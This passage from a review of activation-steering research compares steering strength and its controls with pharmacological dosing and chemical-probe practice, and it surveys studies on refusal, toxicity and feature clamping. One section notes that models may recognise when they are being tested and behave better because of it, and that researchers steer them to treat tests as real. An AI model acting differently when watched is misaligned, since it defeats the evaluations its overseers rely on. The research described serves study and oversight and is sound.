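They sort prompts by whether the unsteered model shows the behaviour, and record the activation at the last token of each prompt. At every layer, v is the difference between the two groups' average activations. They then keep only the directions in which the activations vary most, enough to cover 40% of the total variance. In this smaller space, they measure an activation's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the group with the behaviour, which counts distance along each direction in units of the group's own spread. The limit, ε, is the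 distance within which 95% of the group falls.

Let u be the activation's position relative to the centre and w the steering vector, both rescaled by the group's spread. The steered activation is then u + αw, and it reaches the limit when:

‖u + αw‖² = ε²

This is a quadratic equation in α, and the method uses the larger solution:

α = [−u·w + √((u·w)² − ‖w‖²(‖u‖² − ε²))] / ‖w‖²

In a one-dimensional example, the group is centred on 10 with a spread of 2, the limit is two spreads, and v has length 5, so the far edge of the range is 14. An activation at 4 gets α = 2 and an activation at 9 gets α = 1, which moves both to 14. With more dimensions, the line along which v moves an activation may miss the range. The number under the square root is then negative, and the method uses α = −u·w/‖w‖², which brings the activation as close to the centre as it can get along that line.

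Vogels and colleagues ran the calculation for every token at every layer where v separated the two groups with an F1 above 0.7. They compared the results with fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5, and with MERA, an earlier adaptive method that pushes an activation until its score along v reaches a set threshold. The table averages their results over six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that wrote full answers. A positive score is the share that steering corrected among answers that lacked the behaviour, and a negative score is the share that it spoiled among answers that already showed it.

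| Behaviour | In-Distribution Steering | Fixed at 1 | Fixed at 1.5 | MERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.66 | −0.22 |
| Inventing plausible details | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Perplexity, all three | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 |

In-Distribution Steering was the only method that did reasonably well on all three behaviours, though its perplexity was slightly higher than that of fixed steering. It also had the best average score on five of the six models in tests with single-token answers. For harmful requests, however, a fixed strength of 1 worked about as well. The fixed strength scored slightly higher on three of the models and had lower perplexity on all six.

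The comparison also mixes the benefit of adapting the strength with the benefit of steering more. For short-term rewards on Gemma 2 2B, Vogels and colleagues report an average α over all layers and tokens of 0.33 under their method and 0.08 under the fixed strength of 1. The fixed method may have failed there largely because it steered about a quarter as strongly, and nobody tested fixed strengths above 1.5. Adapting the strength is not enough in itself, since MERA also does so and its output often collapsed on harmful requests. Vogels and colleagues had set MERA's threshold on a task about spam text messages and used the same value everywhere.

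In-Distribution Steering has three settings of its own. The researchers used the same values in every main experiment, but results on Gemma 2 2B depended on them. Steering worked best when the reduced space covered 30–42% of the variance, and weakened when the required F1 rose above about 0.8. Loosening the distance limit made steering slightly more effective, as expected, since that limit sets the steering strength in place of α.

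The distance limit also has weaknesses. It ignores the directions that hold the other 60% of the variance, so an activation can be within the limit and still be off-distribution. It is based on the last tokens of prompts, but the method applies it to every token the model generates. The rule always moves an activation to the far edge of the range when it can, so it uses the strongest push allowed, which may be more than is needed to produce the behaviour.

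### Steering only the tokens that need it

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering varies the strength for a different reason. If the aim is to stop a model from writing insults, there is no need to steer it while it answers a question about geography. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, multiply the push by a number g between 0 and 1 that estimates how much each activation resembles the unwanted behaviour:

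h ← h + gλv

λ is a strength that stays the same for the whole text. To obtain g, the researchers collect 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones, average the activations over each sentence, and reduce the averages to five directions. At each layer they train a logistic classifier to tell the two groups apart:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + b)))

Here θ and b are the classifier's weights and constant. The classifier is trained on whole sentences because nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic, but it calculates g separately for each token as the model writes. If λ is 2, a token with a g of 0.05 receives a push of 0.1v, and a token with a g of 0.95 receives 1.9v.

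The researchers tested three models on prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. For each method, they chose the λ that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. The table gives the resulting toxicity with a difference-of-means vector.

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
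| Same strength for every token | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Strength scaled by g | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

Scaling also reduced toxicity further when Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues combined it with two other steering methods. The extra calculation slowed text generation by only 2–6% compared with ordinary steering.

The limits on perplexity and MMLU protect text unrelated to toxicity, where g should be near zero, but they are a weak check on the quality of the replies that the method does steer. A demonstration used bananas in place of toxic content. At λ = 2, the scaled method let a fairy tale continue normally, while unscaled steering at λ = 1 turned it into a passage about programming. Given a puzzle about a monkey eating bananas, the scaled method avoided bananas, but with the difference-of-means vector its reply had the monkey living in a text file, which suggests that the quality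 of steered replies can be poor.

Because g never exceeds 1, λ sets the maximum steering strength for any token, and researchers still have to tune it. A value that suited unscaled steering will probably be too low for the scaled method, which mainly steers individual toxic tokens. The vector comes from averages over whole sentences, where ordinary words dilute the toxic ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap between toxic and harmless tokens was on average 2.84 times the gap between toxic and harmless sentences, which suggests a λ near 2.84 where unscaled steering would use 1.

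Researchers also have to decide which layers to steer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered every layer for toxicity, but for bananas they steered only those where the classifier was at least 75% accurate. If a classifier learns nothing, g stays near 0.5 and every token gets about half of λ, whether or not it needs steering. The harmless sentences also matter because they define what the method should leave alone. The classifier may misjudge text unlike either set of examples.

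## Controls that separate a concept's effect from the effect of a large push

A strength within the usable range still leaves a question open. Suppose that steering towards honesty makes a model admit its mistakes. The vector may represent honesty, or it may contain something else that has this effect, or any push of that length might have unsettled the model's usual answers. Biologists have the same problem with probes and rely on four checks, each of which has a rough equivalent in steering:

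| Check with a probe | Nearest equivalent in steering |
|---|---|
| Lowest effective dose | A sweep across the full range of strengths |
| Evidence of target engagement | A readout of the concept at later layers or in the text |
| Inactive control | A matched-norm random vector, which is a random direction scaled to the length of the steering vector |
| Orthogonal probe | A second vector built from independent data |

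These pairings are an analogy, and some hold much better than others. Biologists can often order a control along with the probe, while steering researchers have to make their own. The SGC's list of probes gives a negative control and a dose for use in cells. For the probe ME43, these are ME113 and 1 μM.

### Lowest effective dose and the strength sweep

Biologists prefer the lowest effective dose because it binds fewer off-targets. The same reasoning applies well to steering, since a weaker push usually disturbs less of the model. *Genesis Steering* uses a similar practice. For each prompt, the researchers tried every whole-number strength in a set range and recorded the lowest one that changed the answer without degrading the text.

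Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for the opposite end of the range, the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three benchmarks within a limit. Raj steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from each of seven behaviours, then tested the chosen strengths on new questions. Steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to choose the strength and by 12.4 on the new ones.

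The losses in benchmark accuracy were less predictable. With a limit of 1 percentage point, not steering was the best choice in 32 of the 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 kept both their effect and their small accuracy loss on new questions. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 did. Raj required the pessimistic end of each confidence interval to stay within the limit, so some of the failures at 1 point may reflect small samples. But the strengths chosen under the 3-point limit also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, which was not one of the three benchmarks, by an average of 10 points.

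Raj's procedure suits an engineer who wants as much of a behaviour as possible without degrading the model's output, but a researcher studying what a vector represents has more reason to use the lowest strength that gives a clear effect.

### EC50 in chat and in agents

A sweep can also show whether a new setting changes a vector's maximum effect or the strength needed to produce an effect. Pinto investigated this in a single-author study in which an automated AI research loop ran the experiments. In the cases labelled "induce", the aim was to make a model refuse requests more often. Pinto built each vector from chat prompts, then used it both in chat, where the model answered directly, and in an agent setting, where the same instruction appeared inside a multi-turn format for reasoning and calling tools. The tools returned fixed dummy results.

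Each model received the same 200 instructions in both settings at a range of strengths. Pinto discarded incoherent answers and fitted a four-parameter curve to the refusal rates. Pharmacologists usually write such a curve as:

response = r₀ + (r_max − r₀) / (1 + (EC50/α)^k)

Here r₀ is the response without steering, r_max is the plateau, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. If r₀ is 0 and r_max and k are both 1, this becomes the occupancy formula, with EC50 in place of Kd.

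| Model | EC50 in chat | EC50 as an agent | Agent EC50 as a share of chat EC50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |

In the agent setting, Gemma 3 12B reached half its maximum effect at 62% of the dose it needed in chat. Qwen 2.5 7B shifted by nearly the same proportion, although its raw difference was 12 and Gemma's was 886. Qwen 2.5 3B showed no clear shift. Llama needed a higher dose as an agent than in chat, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero if the fit excludes the highest strengths.

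Comparing the settings at a single strength can give a conclusion that depends heavily on the strength chosen. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the vector's effect in the agent setting was 10 times its effect in chat at one strength and 0.8 times at another. At high enough strengths, Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B both had ratios close to 1, even though their EC50s had moved in opposite directions.

The reason the EC50 shifts is less clear. Llama's activations were about 11% shorter in the agent setting, which should have made the same push relatively stronger and lowered the EC50, but the EC50 rose. The chat prompt also told the model to comply, while the agent prompt did not, and this difference alone could make refusal easier to induce in agents. That would fit the results for Gemma and Qwen 2.5 7B but not for Llama.

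### A ceiling, and a fit that went past it

Pinto also set a ceiling on the strengths at which the chat and agent settings can be meaningfully compared. At each strength, the model ran with the real vector and at least five random vectors of matched norm. Pinto measured the gap between the chat and agent results with the real vector and subtracted the typical gap with random vectors. The ceiling is the first strength after this difference peaks at which it falls to zero. An EC50 counts only if it lies below the ceiling in both settings.

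The sweep never reached a ceiling for Gemma 3 12B or the two Qwen models. Llama's ceiling was a strength of 9. At that strength the vector had nearly the same effect in both settings, so the ceiling is probably where both curves had levelled off. The vector may still have produced far more refusals than random vectors did.

OLMo 2 7B failed this test, and its results show how collapsed output can distort a fitted curve. At strength 30 in the agent setting, the refusal rate among coherent answers had risen by 99.5 percentage points, but only 23% of the answers were coherent. At strength 43, only 2 of the 200 answers were coherent, and the measured rise was about zero. The software kept this point in the agent curve but dropped the corresponding point from the chat curve, because no chat answer at that strength was coherent. The two coherent agent answers gave no usable estimate of uncertainty,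 so the software used the smallest uncertainty it allowed, which gave the least reliable point the most weight.

The fitted agent curve therefore sloped downward, with its midpoint at 37.1, in the middle of the collapse. The chat midpoint was 16.7, so the shift was +20.4, which suggests that the agent needed more than twice the dose. Using the strength at which the measured responses first crossed the halfway level instead gives a shift of −3.6. Pinto excluded the case and does not treat −3.6 as correct either. A plot of how many answers remained coherent at each strength would have shown the problem without curve fitting.

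### Target engagement and the readout of a concept

A compound may never reach its target, but a steering vector is certain to be in the layer where the researcher adds it. What the later layers do with it is uncertain. Biologists also want more than proof that a compound reached its target. Arrowsmith and Workman look for a change in the target's activity and, ideally, one in the pathway downstream, and they call this chain of evidence a Pharmacological Audit Trail.

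The simplest readout in steering is how much of v remains in the activations at the last layer. Pinto reports that this amount was 0.83 to 1.16 times as large in the agent setting as in chat, across three model families. The vector evidently persisted through the longer prompt, but this is weak evidence about the concept's effect, because an inserted vector tends to stay in the residual stream whether or not any later layer uses it, and a random vector would often persist too.

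A more demanding readout would measure something that the later layers had to compute. For example, a researcher could train a classifier to recognise joy in later-layer activations from ordinary text, remove the component along v from the steered activations, and check whether the classifier still detects joy.

An earlier method avoids the problem by examining the text that the steered model writes. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, generated 896 short passages with Gemma 2 2B for each vector. They then fed the passages back through the model and used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to record which features were active. A vector's profile is the difference between two averages:

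y = (average feature values on steered text) − (average feature values on unsteered text)

Like testing a compound against a panel of proteins, the profile can reveal effects that nobody thought to look for. One feature was active on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. It turned out to be active only on months that followed a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. Another was active on "say" and increased a feature for "hello". A label based on the text that activates a feature would have given the wrong target in both cases.

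Chalnev and colleagues also used the profiles to design vectors that raise one chosen feature and disturb the others as little as possible. They measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, fitted a linear formula that predicts a vector's profile, and used the formula to build the new vectors. Across nine topics, these vectors averaged 0.36 for combined relevance and coherence at their best strength, compared with 0.22 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.13 for the autoencoder's own directions.

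The profiles have gaps. For the month feature, the largest change by far was in a feature that was active on 45% of tokens and had no recognisable meaning. Because the method uses only finished text, it also cannot distinguish a model that writes about weddings through a hidden pathway from one that does so in the ordinary way.

### What a random vector controls for

To make a matched-norm random vector, a researcher draws a list of random numbers z from a normal distribution and rescales it:

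r = ‖αv‖ · z / ‖z‖

If a steering vector v changes the model's behaviour and many random vectors of the same length do not, length alone does not explain the effect. Raj made this comparison with 20 random vectors for each of 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength. The steering vectors had an average effect of 12.4 percentage points, while the random vectors' average effect was close to zero.

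Comparison with random vectors is now a common control. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, describe it as the standard evidence that a steering effect is specific to its concept. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used it for their diagnoses, and *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires it for any causal claim about a direction. Researchers vary in how thoroughly they apply it. If a single vector is ranked against n random ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.17 for five random vectors and 0.003 for 320. Pinto also discloses that the study never ran a planned check that would have required every vector to beat random ones in chat.

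Two pushes of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because its output is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan therefore match vectors by their effect on unrelated prompts. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities before steering, p, with those after it, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log(p(z) / q(z))

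The sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary. The strength of each vector was adjusted until the average divergence was about 0.1, and the vector was then scored on how far it moved Qwen3 14B away from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The real vector scored 4.23, and none of 320 random vectors reached that. But the top 5% of the random vectors scored 2.35 or more, over half as much as the real one. The average effect of random vectors can be near zero even when some have large effects, because effects in opposite directions cancel. A researcher who tries only one or two random vectors could easily overestimate or underestimate their typical effect.

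Raj also matched the divergence, and the random vectors' effects still averaged close to zero. Neither the size of the push nor the amount of general disruption explains the real vector's effects. The remaining possibility is that the real vector contains something besides its concept.

### Why a random vector is a poor inactive control

A random vector has almost none of the real vector's effect on the target, as an inactive control should, but it also lacks the off-target effects that such a control is meant to keep. This is an argument from geometry, and a small example makes it concrete. Suppose that a unit-length vector for joy also contains a tendency to use exclamation marks, in a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers:

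v = 0.8 × joy + 0.6 × exclamation

In this example, the joy and exclamation-mark directions have length one and are at right angles. At α = 10, the steering vector moves the activation by 8 along the joy direction and by 6 along the exclamation-mark direction. A random vector of length 10 in 4,096 dimensions typically moves it by about 10/√4,096, or 0.16, along each. If readers rate the text as more cheerful with the steering vector but not with the random one, the cause could be the joy direction, the exclamation-mark direction or both.

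A better control would be the real vector without its target component. If t is a unit vector for the target, the control is:

v_control = v − (v·t)t

In the example, this leaves 0.6 × exclamation, so at α = 10 the control pushes by 6 along exclamation and not at all along joy. If readers still find the text more cheerful, exclamation marks are at least part of the reason. The control should keep its shorter length, because rescaling it to 10 would exaggerate the off-target push. Since the control is shorter, the random vector is still the better check on size.

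Estimating t is difficult. If the researcher uses the same texts for t as for v, the two are identical and subtracting t from v leaves nothing. An estimate from other texts may also contain exclamation marks, in which case subtracting it would remove some of the off-target component along with the target. Chemists have a similar problem when a methyl group that blocks binding to the target also blocks binding to an off-target.

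The closest experiment, reported by Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, shows that steering vectors can outperform random vectors without acting mainly on the intended concept. They asked four models whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with the answers lettered A, B and C. Their vectors shifted the difference in log-probability between the intended answer and the alternative by 4.63 more than random vectors did. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. The push towards the original letter stayed between 3.0 and 4.1, while the push towards the intended meaning ranged from −1.0 to 2.2, which indicates that the vectors acted largely on letters.

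Gao and colleagues then located the few directions that most affect the choice of letter and split each vector in two. The part along those directions had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remaining 84.6% produced 1.0%. Testing the remaining part alone is the reverse of using an inactive control, because it removes the off-target component and keeps what should have been the target. That part followed the intended meaning no better than the whole vector did, so the vector may have contained little of the concept that the models could use. In a different task, however, which was to judge whether actions were good or bad, the vectors followed meaning more than letters under every reassignment.

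Luo, Liang and Xuan found that a shuffled vector, which seems to avoid the problem of finding t, often still contains the concept. To make one, the researcher takes the pairs of examples behind a difference-of-means vector, swaps the "with" and "without" labels in about half of them at random, and averages again. The texts and the method stay the same, and the concept should cancel out. But a quarter of the paper's 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, where 1 means the same direction. Swapping labels shrinks the concept's contribution to the average, but it shrinks everything else too, and rescaling the vector to the usual strength restores both. Adding more pairs does not help, because both shrink at the same rate.

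Four of the shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had a cosine above 0.8 with it. By the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance, the real vector did not outperform the shuffled ones. This does not show that the real vector is non-specific, because the shuffled vectors with the largest effects were close copies of it. Virologists had the same problem with the Chikungunya protease inhibitor, because its proposed control also suppressed the virus.

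### Reversing the vector

As a control, a researcher can subtract the steering vector instead of adding it, which has no obvious chemical counterpart. The reversed push has the same length, so an effect that comes only from disturbance should appear in both directions, while an effect of the concept should change sign. In the *SteerCheck* experiment, reversing the vector changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90.

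Raj found that when models wrote free text, steering them towards inventing facts and steering them away from it both raised a judging model's rating of that tendency, from 1.86 out of 4 without steering to about 2.08. Sycophancy ratings moved in the intended directions, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering. The vectors for invention had worked on multiple-choice questions, so the failure appeared only when the models had to write.

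Subtracting v reverses the push on exclamation marks as well as the effect of the concept, so reversal cannot separate the concept from whatever else the vector contains. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* therefore adds a comparison with a related concept. A vector for Paris should make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, and a vector for Tokyo should do the opposite. Two vectors that only made city names in general more likely would both fail this test.

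### A second vector from independent data

"Orthogonal" means something different for chemical probes than it does in geometry. Two steering vectors for the same concept should overlap in the concept and differ in everything else, so they should not be at right angles, where they would have no direction in common.

The two sets of examples need to differ in subject, wording and answer format, and preferably in how the researcher turns them into a vector. For example, one vector might come from averaging over stories and the other from a sparse autoencoder. Fresh examples alone are not enough, because if both sets mark the intended answer with the letter C, both vectors will contain the letter, much as two derivatives of rapamycin are likely to share its off-targets.

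Lee and Schapira (2021), in *The Promise and Peril of Chemical Probe Negative Controls*, conclude that two unrelated probes make a better check than a probe with its inactive control. *Reproducibility of science* relays stricter advice than the rule of two, calling for at least two active compounds with different structures and two inactive relatives. The equivalent for steering would be two vectors from dissimilar data, each with a copy that lacks the target component. The second vector also makes those copies easier to produce because it provides an independent estimate of t.

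Some experiments provide part of the needed control. Pinto rebuilt one model's refusal vector from prompts in the agent format and found a shift in the same direction, so the shift in that model did not depend on building the vector in chat. Raj built one sycophancy vector from questions about language research and another from questions about politics, then tested each on the other subject. The behaviour moved as intended in 14 of 16 cases, and the confidence interval excluded zero in 9. Where a vector had a clear effect on its original subject, its effect on the new subject was typically a little under half as large.

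That is reasonable evidence that the vectors contain something more general than politics or language research. The lost half may have depended on the subject. However, both vectors came from questions with two answer options, so any flaw in that format could affect both.

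## Where the comparison between probes and steering holds and where it fails

The comparison holds best for dose. Compounds and steering vectors both tend to affect more than their target as the dose or strength rises, so a result at a single setting is hard to interpret in either field. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), like other steering experiments, found that moderate strengths gave the best combined score for concept, fluency and instruction following.

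Selectivity is also a matter of degree in both fields. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. Software had labelled one feature "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin". When they steered strongly against this feature as the model continued a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The words "coffee" and "coffin" have unrelated meanings but share their first four letters, much as two proteins with unrelated functions can have similar binding pockets.

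In both fields, a limit found in one system may not suit another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and the results varied widely; the original studies had used only a handful of models. But pharmacologists can pool their measurements, because a compound is the same molecule in every laboratory. The public website Probe Miner covers more than 300,000 small molecules and 2,300 human proteins, according to the Institute of Cancer Research's *Use combined chemical probe resources to select best tools for biomedical research* (2019). A steering vector belongs to one layer of one model, so researchers generally have to rebuild it and find its usable range again for the next model.

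### Whether the usable range shrinks as models grow

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a model can recover from weak steering, while strong steering damages its abilities. It suggests that the usable range between the two may eventually disappear if more capable models can recover from stronger steering.

The author had Claude run a small experiment on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, which is a falcon. At each steering strength, the models answered a question about what type of bird a caracara is, and the author plotted how often the reply contained "owl". The models also answered five simple Python questions under the same steering. A strength was usable if the model gave the wrong bird but could still write code.

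The smaller models had a usable range, but the larger ones became incoherent before they started to say "owl". The range again narrowed with size when the three smallest models were tested on two more questions, using vectors that contrasted Sydney with Canberra and Venus with Mercury.

This evidence is very informal. It covers three factual questions, each with a vector from a single pair of words, and one wrong answer in the coding test moved the score by 20 percentage points. The owl vector also pushed away from "hawk" instead of the correct answer, "falcon", whereas the other two vectors pushed directly against the correct answer. In the comments, the author attributed most of the difficulty to false facts being unusually hard to steer towards, and perhaps to a lack of skill at steering. The difference between small and large models was more worrying.

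The author chose a false fact to imitate one safety use of steering. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour less informative, and researchers can steer them towards treating the test as real. But a model is much less certain about whether it is being tested than about Australia's capital. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more redundant circuits spread over more layers, which makes the facts harder to override with a simple vector. If so, the result may be weak evidence about steering a model's tone or its willingness to refuse.

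There is better evidence that some models recover from steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, gave five models 38 requests for explanations while boosting an unrelated autoencoder feature at every generated token. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant explanation. Successful restarts like this occurred in 3.8% of the model's steered responses and in under 1% of those from the four smaller models. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a second attempt.

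Recovery was most common slightly below the steering strength that McKenzie and colleagues set as each feature's threshold. Weaker steering had little effect, and stronger steering produced repetition. Much of the correction seems to come from the model reading its own text, since an unsteered model also corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases when given an off-topic opening to continue. However, the text after a correction stayed on topic better than that explanation predicts. The researchers could not separate the effect of model size from those of architecture and training, and they counted only recoveries that the model announced. Recovery also succeeded only 3.8% of the time, so steering can still work in most cases. Cells can compensate for an inhibitor too, for instance by making more of the blocked protein, so recovery alone does not distinguish steering from chemical probes.

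Other experiments found that larger models were easier to steer:

- *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered models towards calling a different tool, such as another outside program. Eight instruction-trained models with at least 4 billion parameters switched reliably at strengths between 0.5 and 1, with no decline at the higher strengths tested. Most smaller models needed more, and a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters did not respond at all.
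- *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) counted 5 steerable concepts out of 23 in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 9 in one with 6.9 billion.
- *Look Before You Steer* (2026) changed how often Gemma 2 models refused requests. In the 2-billion-parameter model, 88 of 100 features reached the required effect within the tested strengths, compared with 73 of 75 in the 9-billion-parameter model.

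The Gemma 2 comparison used layer 20 in both models, about three-quarters of the way through the smaller one and halfway through the larger. In the smaller model, moving two layers later raised the share of failures from 12% to 27%, so depth may explain part of the apparent effect of size. The Pythia and Gemma 2 results also concern whether steering takes effect, not at what strength it starts to do damage. The tool-calling result is the most direct challenge to the forum post because it includes the same Gemma 3 family, but choosing a tool requires much less coherent writing than an essay. Size alone does not determine how steerable a model is. It remains unclear whether the usable range narrows for particular tasks, such as overriding a well-known fact.

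### Is a steering vector like a drug?

In the comments on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, one reader compared steering to taking a drug such as LSD. The drug's effect depends on the dose, and people may notice the effect and try to resist it. Another reader replied that drugs change how the brain runs, not the specific information it holds. They argued that no drug makes people believe they have a particular name or bring up rabbits in every conversation. They thought a drug was more like a general setting such as temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The first reader accepted much of this but still found the comparison between dosage and steering strength useful.

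The objection is a good one against comparing steering with psychoactive drugs. It is weaker against the comparison with chemical probes, which biologists use to change one named component rather than a person's general state of mind. But a probe still carries no content, because it only makes a protein do less, or sometimes more, of what it already does. The owl vector, by contrast, specifies a particular bird, and a researcher can build a vector for almost any distinction that two sets of texts express.

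That flexibility makes the target less certain. EZH2 is a protein with a known gene and structure, and it exists whether or not a compound binds it selectively. With a steering vector, the researcher also has to show that the target exists. Subtracting two average activations always gives a direction, even if no later layer uses it to represent the intended concept.

### Saturation and two kinds of damage

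A chemical probe can bind no more of its target once it occupies every copy of the protein, but a researcher can lengthen a steering vector without limit. The model's output does level off, but only after the vector affects it far more than the prompt does.

Pharmacologists have a reason to stop raising a probe's concentration once it has occupied nearly all of its target, because any new effect at a higher concentration probably comes from something else. Steering researchers cannot measure a target filling up, so they have to set the limit in some other way, such as by checking the generated text or comparing the steered activations with natural ones.

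Steering strength can also be negative, whereas an inhibitor can remove all of a protein's activity but cannot push it below zero. A sparse autoencoder feature is never negative on ordinary text, yet Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set one to minus five times its largest natural value.

Off-target binding is also an imperfect model for the damage that strong steering causes. When a compound binds a second protein, chemists can identify that protein, measure a separate Kd for it and perhaps redesign the compound to avoid it. Damage from off-distribution activations often has no single cause. It is more like aggregation, which disturbs many proteins at once. Both can start abruptly and depend heavily on the amount. The strength at which damage starts varies between vectors, as the aggregation threshold does between compounds. When McKenzie and colleagues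 applied the same boost to every feature, some produced gibberish while others had little effect.

Some side effects, such as the abortion feature's influence on Claude's answers about immigration, do resemble a probe binding to a second protein. A cleaner vector is a better remedy for these than a lower strength, though lowering the strength may be enough for off-distribution damage.

The detergent test for aggregation is roughly comparable to using the diffusion model to return steered activations towards their normal range. If a behaviour persists after this correction, it probably did not depend on the activations being outside that range. This test is less decisive than the detergent test, because the correction may also remove part of the intended steering, and an activation that looks normal can still work through a hidden pathway.

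### What researchers can record

Steering researchers have far better access to the system they disturb than biologists using chemical probes. Chris Olah's 2021 essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that they can record every neuron in an artificial network for as many inputs as they like, without laboratory work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, describes this level of access and control as impossible in biological systems. Researchers can also run the same model on the same prompt with and without the steering vector. A biologist cannot observe the same cell both treated and untreated, so has to compare treated cells with similar untreated ones.

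Measurements of proteins in single cells show how large the gap is. Laboratories cannot copy proteins to get enough material to measure, as they can with DNA. *Single‐Cell and Spatial Omics*, a review, reports that one of the best methods of 2025 detected more than 5,000 proteins in single cells and measured the amounts of about half the proteins that the cells make. Another 2025 experiment, described in *Challenging the Astral mass analyzer to quantify up to 5,300 proteins*, found between 1,801 and just over 5,300 groups of proteins per cell, depending on the cell's size and how the researchers searched the data.

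Even those counts overstate what the methods detect. *Proteomics—The State of the Field* notes that a recent leading study covered a median of only 12.9% of each protein's sequence in single cells. Cells often modify a protein after making it, and the study would miss a modification in the other 87%.

A complete record of a model does not fully explain it, however. A biologist who detects a probe on BRD4 has much less data but knows which protein the probe is on, whereas the numbers in an activation are unlabeled. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 autoencoder features were active on an average token, and together accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Templeton and colleagues believed that they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. Liu and Chen had every activation available, and their tests still missed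 many of the pathways they had planted.

### What strong doses can reveal

Complete records make strong steering more useful than a comparable overdose of a compound. In one of the best-known steering experiments, Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the part their autoencoder could reconstruct and a remainder. They clamped one feature, holding it at a chosen value at every token, and left the remainder alone. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its largest natural value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge.

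Anthropic opened a steered version of Claude to the public for 24 hours in May 2024. *Golden Gate Claude* describes some typical replies. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic warned users to expect odd and even jarring behaviour.

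The appendix to *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the researchers usually had to set a feature far beyond its natural range to get interesting effects. Perhaps this is because ordinary text about a subject activates several related features at once and they were raising only one, so a large value may partly make up for the missing features. They usually worked between −10 and 10 times the natural maximum. At 100 times, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

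The clearest case for strong steering is a feature for errors in computer code. It was active on mistakes in Python, C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. With correct code in the prompt, clamping the feature at three times its maximum made the model invent an error message. With faulty code, clamping it at minus five times its maximum made the model give the result that the code would have produced without the bug. Steering that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce a well-formed error message in one direction and the correct result in the other, so the form of the output is evidence about what the feature promotes.

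These demonstrations are less informative about what a feature does at ordinary values. The bridge feature's strongest natural activations nearly all occur on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occur on other landmarks and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, another forum post, objects that most text that activates the feature is unrelated to the Golden Gate Bridge. Naming the feature after its strongest activations therefore leaves out most of what ordinarily activates it, and clamping it at ten times its natural maximum does not test its ordinary behavior either.

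Pharmacologists may screen a compound at a high concentration, such as 10 μM, to see which proteins it can affect at all, then measure the concentration needed to affect each one. Clamping a feature to a high value can serve as a similar first screen if the researcher follows it with weaker steering, or with an experiment that removes the feature from the model's activations on text where it is naturally active.

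### Controlling a model and explaining it

How much a side effect matters depends on what the researcher wants. Albert Antolin, a pharmacologist at the Institute of Cancer Research, notes that probes have to be more selective than many drugs. Blagg and Workman point out that a drug's action on a second protein may help prevent resistance, but the same action can ruin an experiment on what the first protein does.

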